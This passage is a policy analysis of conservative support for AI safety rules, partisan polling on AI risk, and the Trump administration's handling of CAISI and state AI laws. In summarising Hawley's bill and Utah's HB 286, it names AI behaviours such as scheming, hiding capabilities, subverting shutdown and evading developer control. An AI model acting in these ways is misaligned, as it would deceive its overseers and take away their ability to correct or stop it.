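Bannon then signed two declarations alongside people he would normally oppose. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeated the demand and added others, including limits on concentrated power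 and legal liability for AI companies. Signing a declaration takes little commitment, and the October statement listed worries from economic obsolescence to extinction, so we can't tell from Bannon's signature which of them moved him. But a ban goes much further than anything in California's SB 53.

### Hawley's bill with Blumenthal

Hawley has put the most detailed version of these fears into a bill, which he introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, on 29 September 2025, the day Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying, even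 as open source, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents includes:

- loss of control, for example when a system pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts a shutdown
- "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do
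- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists
- threats to critical infrastructure
- serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or the labor market.

Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

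A company that cooperated fully with the tests could release a model that had done badly on them, so the bill is weaker than the letter to Trump on the point the signatories cared about most. The bill is also loosely drafted. Its definition of loss of control covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include a chatbot that writes more than the user requested. Still, deception and resistance to shutdown are central subjects of AI safety research, and Hawley has gone further into them than most Democrats. His public case for the bill was more conventional. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) emphasizes national security, civil liberties and workers.

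### Families, churches and governors

Michael Toscano, who runs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, asked the administration in January 2026 for a working group on technology and the family, and for an AI council that would include religious Americans. He told Mitchell that the technology companies treat AI as fragile and in need of protection, when families and children are the ones who need it. Four months after these modest requests, he signed the letter demanding approval before release.

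Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist, heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that advocates a cautious approach to the technology. His colleague Peyton Hornberger told Woolf that people skeptical of AI worry about immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and about long-term or existential threats. Steinhauser thinks the central issue for the right is "man's place in the cosmos", because many evangelicals believe that God gave humans a special position that nothing else should take. Religious concern doesn't always lead to a demand for restraint. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down.

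In 2025, 17 Republican governors, well over half of the party's total, objected to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation to defend their states' powers. They included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary. In their letter, they praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and gave no sign that they feared losing control of AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the ban because it threatened child protection laws that Texas had just passed, although she wanted the state to keep its light regulation.

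Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. The Senate then removed the ban almost unanimously. Blackburn has since written a bill for a single federal rulebook that protects "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She says Trump asked her to introduce it.

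### Utah's frontier AI bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, proposed a law for Utah that was much closer to what AI safety groups want. The January 2026 version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, applies mainly to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model could do so by assisting with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or "evading control" of its developer or user.

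Companies would have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if a critical incident put people in imminent danger. They would also have to tell the state every three months about the risks of models they use internally. Popular chatbots that minors are likely to use would need a separate child protection plan. Fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

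Utah's HB 286 passed its committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS. The White House then opposed it. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence White House memo dated 12 February, calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda" but gives no reasons. KUER (2026) reports that Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked.

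Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. That gave Fiefia a reason to emphasize children, and in the floor debate he told the story of Adam, a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. He said the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety procedures. But most of HB 286's requirements deal with catastrophic risk, so the White House could have applied the exception to the bill's child safety provisions and still objected to the rest.

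After the memo, the Republican majority leader in the Utah House moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House speaker promised to keep studying the subject and said he understood the administration's concerns. Other Republicans were angrier, and Mintz (2026) quotes a joint letter by Republican state lawmakers who were "deeply concerned" about officials pressuring Utah and other states. In the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), a defender of the bill pointed out that it created no new agency and gave private lawyers no new right to sue.

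As the Bull Moose Project complained, HB 286 resembles SB 53, which is evidence that its ideas came from California. But the committee's unanimous vote shows that Utah Republicans were willing to adopt them until the White House objected.

### Are they worried about the same thing?

Only some of these conservatives put loss of control at the center of their case.

| Advocate | Main stated concern | What they want |
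|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Jobs and the power of technology companies | Testing and government approval before release |
| Josh Hawley | Loss of control, national security and jobs | Compulsory federal testing |
| Joe Allen | Faith, and a machine greater than the human mind | State laws that slow the companies |
| Amy Kremer, Humans First | Chatbots that harm children and vulnerable adults | Testing and government approval before release |
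| Michael Toscano, Institute for Family Studies | Family life and children | A voice for families in AI policy; approval before release |
| Brendan Steinhauser, Alliance for Secure AI | Humanity's special place in creation | Testing and government approval before release |
| Doug Fiefia | Children's safety | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Angela Paxton | Children's safety and states' powers | Freedom for states to pass their own laws |

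Someone can support a policy for reasons its inventors don't share. A mother who distrusts OpenAI because of what a chatbot told a teenager may want the company to publish its safety plans as much as a researcher who fears a machine takeover does. But different motives make the alliance fragile. A good law on children's chatbots might satisfy Paxton but would do almost nothing about bioweapons or models that resist shutdown.

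The oddest case is Kremer, who says she became involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults harm themselves, yet much of the argument in the letter she organized is about bioweapons, infrastructure and financial markets. The letter also mentions children and workers, and people often broaden their views once they take up a cause. Still, her critics allege roughly that the policy came first and the conservative organizers later, and the mismatch is what one would expect if they were right.

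### Who pays for the conservative groups?

Humans First began as a cross-party experiment. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a March meeting in a New York church hall where Allen represented the right. The organizers included Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work with the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as a conservative organization under Kremer, who said the left and the right "operate in completely different ways".

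According to the Examiner, Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored SB 1047, and "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. The article doesn't make clear whether this money funded the project or only the center. Kremer assumed in her reply that it went to the center. She said that Moskovitz had not given the center anything for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. Even if this is true, an established AI safety organization started the group. Critics are right that it did not arise spontaneously among Trump's supporters, but this doesn't show that Kremer or the pastors who signed her letter are insincere.

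The Institute for Family Studies received $550,000 from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, two months after Toscano signed the letter. The money therefore can't simply have bought his signature, though the two organizations may already have been discussing a grant. The Future of Life Institute, which also organized the superintelligence statement, is an important supporter of conservative AI safety work. The largest known donations it has received came from Vitalik Buterin and Elon Musk, so conservative groups can depend on the same funders as the rest of the movement without depending on Democratic donors.

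Like most nonprofits, the Alliance for Secure AI does not have to name its donors publicly, so private foundations' tax returns are one way to find out who funds it. Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some right-of-center AI policy work until October 2025, so it is less likely to have funded any conservative group's early budget.

*AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that the group hoped to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans. Anthropic made its second gift to Public First Action that month, so it may be helping to pay for an effort to win over conservatives. The Bull Moose Project had already accused the wider AI safety movement of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover".

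Some hired lobbyists can plausibly be described as cover, but that explains much less about the politicians. Hawley won a six-year term in 2024 and introduced his bill before Public First had spent anything on elections. The 17 governors were protecting their own powers. Bannon had been attacking the technology companies for more than a year before the letter, and his audience would be worth having no matter who paid for Humans First.

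### Republicans and the "hoax"

After Trump said in September 2026 that AI destroying humanity was a "hoax", more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, said, "It's not a hoax." Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who seldom disagree with Trump, also disagreed with him on this.

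John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the central fear of AI safety researchers when he described a "Terminator risk" that AI systems could become something like an independent species and "no longer work for us". Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York said Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. Outside Congress, Nicastro (2026) argued in The American Conservative article *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that the need for a political response was becoming more urgent.

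Other Republicans sided with Trump, mostly by questioning the AI companies' motives. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying that much of the alarm looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation always wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own security products. *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026), a Washington Examiner column, agreed with the president and described Democrats as marching "in lockstep" behind the leaders of the AI companies.

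The two sides were closer than the word "hoax" suggests. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the claim, saying the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. Budd opposed a slowdown because China would not slow down, but he wanted the companies to focus their engineering on safety. Saying the danger is real also doesn't commit a senator to any particular law, and MS NOW found that the dissenters struggled to say what their party's policy should be.

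### How much influence do they have?

A dozen lawmakers would be less than 5 percent of the Republicans in Congress, though MS NOW didn't ask all of them. Hawley's bill is a better measure, because other senators could have co-sponsored it. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one Democratic co-sponsor and no Republicans in the weeks after Hawley introduced the bill. It went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that a year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, and cited recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms".

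Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes an AI product for children, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national security groups make up at least 80 percent of Trump's base. He gave no evidence for the number, and his company might benefit from rules on children's AI. Polls do show that many Trump voters are worried about AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17 percent of Trump voters said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity.

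So far these conservatives have been much better at stopping legislation than at passing it. They helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, which people could oppose for many reasons. A federal law on frontier models needs agreement on details and a president willing to sign it. In Utah, one sentence from the White House apparently stopped a popular bill. These conservatives are a minority among Republican officeholders, but not a marginal one, because they agree with most Republican governors on state powers and include some of Trump's best-known supporters.

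The administration has also moved toward them since May. At its first meeting, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) could describe a Democratic bill that requires approval before release as in effect formalizing what the administration was already doing. That is close to what Bannon and Kremer had asked for, though their letter may not have caused the change.

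Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, is one of three House members behind the draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous model. Public First's Republican super PAC had spent money supporting Maloy. A critic can suspect that the money bought her help, but the PAC may have chosen her because she already agreed with it. Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original version of Lori Trahan's bill, had not joined the revised one. Democrats will need four Republican votes in the new Senate, and Hawley is an obvious candidate, but no Republican senator had yet signed on to any of the three main bills.

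## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk?

Most Republican voters think AI is developing too fast, which puts them closer to Josh Hawley than to Donald Trump. Democrats are more likely to think so, and much more likely to want stronger government action. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether pollsters ask about worry, catastrophe or regulation, and reports on polls often don't distinguish between them. A voter can dislike AI because of layoffs without expecting it to kill anyone, or expect a catastrophe and still oppose a slowdown because they think China would carry on.

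### Worry about AI

On 24–28 September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent of all adults thought it was too slow. According to AP-NORC (2026), the sample included 669 Republicans, counting people who lean towards the party, and the margin of error for this group was 4.7 points, so the true Republican figure could be slightly below half. The margin of error on the difference between the parties is only about 6 points, so chance can't explain the 22-point gap.

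Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life in 2023, but the gap had closed by 2025. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the figures were 50 percent for Republicans and 51 percent for Democrats, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Pew Research Center, 2025). Among all adults, the share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people (Pew Research Center, 2026).

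This history is some evidence against David Sacks's claim that a donor-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" taught Americans to distrust AI. Republicans distrusted AI more than Democrats did for at least two years, which would be odd if Democratic donors had produced the distrust. The money may still have had some effect, perhaps on the Democrats whose concern has grown since.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want development slowed rather than stopped. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

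### Belief in a catastrophe

Depending on the question, between about a quarter and three-quarters of Americans appear to believe that AI could destroy humanity.

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).
- In a Politico poll published on 16 September, 63 percent saw a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the threshold as a "moderate risk".
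- In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Of these, 38 percent of all adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

These results are compatible. A voter who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction could say that it isn't likely, that it is a real possibility, and that it concerns them. Some of the difference may also reflect a change in opinion, because the attack on Hugging Face and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown came between the first poll and the other two.

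The party split seems to have reversed since 2023, but the polls that suggest this are only weakly comparable. In August 2023, YouGov found that 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). In a YouGov poll for The Economist on 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). The later question was not specifically about extinction, and the 29 percent excludes any Republicans who called the risks "somewhat serious".

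Many Americans worry about a different danger than the one Trump called a hoax. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. AI safety advocates work on both, so a voter who dismisses the idea of a robot uprising may still want companies to test whether a model can help terrorists.

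### Support for regulation

More people support regulating AI than expect it to cause a catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

With 86 percent of adults supporting the safety standards, most Republicans must have supported them, whatever the party split was. If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 40 percent of adults, and all of the 14 percent who did not support the standards were Republicans, then 35 percent of Republicans (14/40) did not support them and 65 percent did. The same calculation for the question about human survival guarantees only that about a third of Republicans were concerned. The poll is therefore much stronger evidence of bipartisan support for safety standards than of bipartisan fear of extinction.

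Party differences are larger when the question is about the government's record. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. Eighty percent of Democrats said too little, compared with 58 percent of Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Only 9 percent of Republicans said too much. In the same survey, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans said AI would have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years.

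Republicans and Democrats have similar worries about AI but differ much more about regulation. The survey question may be one reason. Trump runs the government in 2026, so saying that it has done too little is partly a criticism of him, which Democrats are more willing to make than Republicans. Trust in business may also matter. Gallup (2026) finds that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, but Republicans are the most trusting group.

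China is another reason. The AP-NORC poll found that about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say so. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on the environment. In Politico's poll, Americans were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. But when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development, with majorities in every group. The wording matters here too, because "careful" doesn't suggest a drawback the way "fall behind" does.

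Voters agree less about who should regulate AI. Annenberg's February–March survey offered only two choices, and Republicans preferred the federal government to the states as the lead regulator by 47 percent to 15. Democrats preferred it by 57 percent to 15. Fox News offered more options, and voters divided almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress. These answers lend some support to the case for a single federal rulebook, but wanting one doesn't mean supporting a ban on state laws in the meantime.

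### Did Trump's "hoax" posts change Republican opinion?

Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a party leader's signal to supporters about what position to take. Trump gave a clear one on 14 September, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. If Republicans followed it, their concern should have fallen soon afterwards.

Two polls on the speed of AI fit that prediction. In YouGov (2026), conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll, taken ten days after Trump's posts, the figures were 54 and 76 percent. Taken at face value, the gap grew from 5 points to 22, mostly because Republicans became less concerned.

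| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Trump's posts** | | | |
| WIOD, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
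| **After Trump's posts** | | | |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

But YouGov and AP-NORC use different panels and different wording, and either difference could change a result by several points. The Annenberg survey also found a 22-point gap on regulation two months before Trump's posts, so the posts can't have caused all of the division in September. In the fortnight that included 14 September, Democratic leaders were also demanding action on AI and AI executives were calling for a slowdown, and Democratic voters could have been responding to those statements.

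Quinnipiac did ask one question in the same form before and after the posts. In September, 53 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence against a collapse in concern, although a fall among Republicans and a rise among Democrats could have cancelled each other out. The question was also about everyday harm, which Trump had said much less about.

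The poll taken closest to Trump's posts suggests that many of his supporters had not made up their minds about his AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18 percent put innovation first. While 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. Those undecided Republicans would be the easiest for him to persuade if he kept repeating the message.

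Republicans had already moved away from Trump on a related subject. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of Republicans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent, even though Trump favors the industry's expansion. Data centers affect electricity bills and local scenery, so people can form opinions about them without cues from politicians. Few voters have direct experience of a model that resists shutdown, so those cues could have more influence on that issue.

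A survey experiment could separate Trump's influence from everything else that happened in September. Researchers would show Republicans the same proposal, such as compulsory testing of frontier models, and randomly vary whether the text attributed it to Trump, to Democrats in Congress or to nobody. If support differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, the label would be the cause. With 500 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be about 6 points, and reducing it to 3 would take more than 2,000 per group. Researchers should run the same test on Democrats, who might turn against a testing rule if they thought it was Trump's.

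### Which party do voters trust with AI?

If voters saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, those who want it would probably trust Democrats more to handle AI. Poll results conflict on whether they do.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2026 | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | Small Republican edge |
| Rasmussen Reports, September 2026 | Significant Democratic advantage |
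| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |

Fox News (2026) describes its result as within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports the New York Times/Siena figure, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported the opposite finding a week later. AP-NORC's poll is the most informative of the four because it let people reject both parties, which was the most popular choice, whereas a poll that makes respondents pick a party will mostly measure their existing party loyalty.

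Most voters wanted new AI regulations and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

These findings are compatible with the evidence about AI safety's donors and staff, because a movement run largely by Democrats can ask for something that most Republicans want. But they make it hard to call the movement's aims left-wing, at least when those aims are testing and safety standards. Polls show less support for a pause. When Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development, 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

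### What if voters agree but leaders don't?

Voters' agreement gives politicians little reason to act if few people base their votes on the issue. In the poll Jain describes, only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, and they made up more than 90 percent of those who thought extinction likely. The poll predates the alarm of September, when 71 percent of voters told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)). But a Republican voter who tells a pollster this may still prefer almost any Republican candidate to a Democrat who promises guardrails.

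A Republican legislator therefore risks more by defying Trump, who can endorse a primary opponent, than by disappointing constituents who barely notice. That may be why Utah's Republicans abandoned a bill that their own committee had passed unanimously. The agreement among voters could also be fragile, since people who rarely think about an issue aren't strongly attached to their opinion of it.

Trust in regulators has already changed along party lines. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found the same pattern this February. Yet in a January Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, about the same share as in 2023. The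 most likely explanation is that Republicans gained trust and Democrats lost it when the presidency changed parties. If so, Republican support for federal testing of AI models may depend partly on whether a Republican is in charge of the tests.

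## How did AI safety advocates lose access to the Trump administration?

AI safety advocates lost much of their access on the day Trump took office, because most of the officials they knew left with Biden. Trump also cancelled the compulsory reporting rules and told his officials to fight state AI laws, but his administration kept the government's testing body and signed agreements with three more companies to test their models before release. The partisan label seems to have hurt people looking for government jobs more than it hurt the proposals they supported.

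### The repeal of Biden's order

The Republican Party promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, claiming that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. The party had therefore combined its dislike of regulation with its dislike of the left more than a year before David Sacks wrote about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But it was criticizing Biden, not effective altruism or Dustin Moskovitz.

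Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later (GovCIO Media, 2025). The replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

The complaint about social agendas fits the discrimination provisions in Biden's order much better than its rules on reporting tests for bioweapons and cyberattacks. But Trump revoked the whole order, including the safety rules. This may be the best example of AI safety advocates losing a policy because of their association with left-wing causes, though an administration that disliked reporting rules might have cancelled them anyway.

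### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Vance's speech was a very clear signal to advocates, but his reasons were mostly economic. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a new industry and that established companies might welcome such regulation. Any government that disliked regulation could have given much the same speech, even if it had no view on who funds AI safety.

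### From AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), left the same month. She had come from Biden's White House, and officials like her usually leave when the presidency changes parties. More unusually, the administration was dismissing recently hired workers across the government. This threatened almost all of AISI's staff, who were recent hires because the institute was so new. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 February that advocates feared deep cuts at the institute and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". The dismissals hit agencies of every kind, so they are weak evidence that anyone had singled out AI safety.

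On 3 June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he was renaming the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute had no power to censor or regulate, so Lutnick was apparently objecting to a reputation that the word "safety" had acquired.

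The new center's duties were close to the old ones. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's list left out models that evade human control, which Biden's order had included. This is the danger people usually have in mind when they call someone a doomer. Lutnick also added work that Biden's officials had emphasized less, such as looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" rules abroad.

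Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called the change "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and towards speed. Both were partly right. The group had a reason to sound pleased, since it wanted the administration to keep listening to it, but the center did continue testing models.

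### What the Action Plan kept

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a plan for winning the "AI race", accompanied by three executive orders, on "woke" AI in government, data center permits and exports of American AI. Most of the plan deals with innovation, infrastructure and competition with other countries.

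It also contains several measures that AI safety researchers had wanted for years. The administration proposed:

- a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how AI models work inside, controlling them and protecting them from attack
- tests by CAISI of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- recruitment of leading AI researchers into federal agencies, including CAISI
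- a rule that institutions with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programs from its guidance on AI risk. In January Trump had revoked Biden's rules on bias and safety together. By July his officials still rejected the bias rules but kept part of the safety rules.

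In the copy of the plan published by Chiang, the introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, Marco Rubio and David Sacks. Sacks therefore put his name to federal research on controlling AI models, but less than three months later he accused Anthropic, which had warned about losing control of such models, of fear-mongering.

### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, asked the commerce secretary to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He made exceptions for rules on child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchases of AI.

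This was a bigger defeat for safety advocates than anything in the Action Plan, because they had won their main legal requirements in California and were about to win more in New York. But in the order, Trump singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. His main argument was that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. People with no opinion about effective altruists had been making that argument since at least the debate over California's Senate Bill 1047.

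### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and was out by Thursday. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which unnamed sources said the White House had pushed him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, though it may be relying on the Post.

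Other officials were dealing with Anthropic itself the same week that Burns, a former employee of the company, lost a government job. Anthropic had just restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that on 17 April, three days before Burns started, an official said Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, would meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to discuss the model. Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos.

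The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Critics could not call Fall a Biden official or an effective altruist, but he lasted only three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July. It gave no reason, according to the Ukrainian report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). That month the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities, without listing CAISI among the participating agencies. The center was struggling for influence even under a director whose politics should have helped it.

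### Early access to new models

While its leadership was changing, CAISI gained wider access to the companies' models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements under Biden in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect Trump's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

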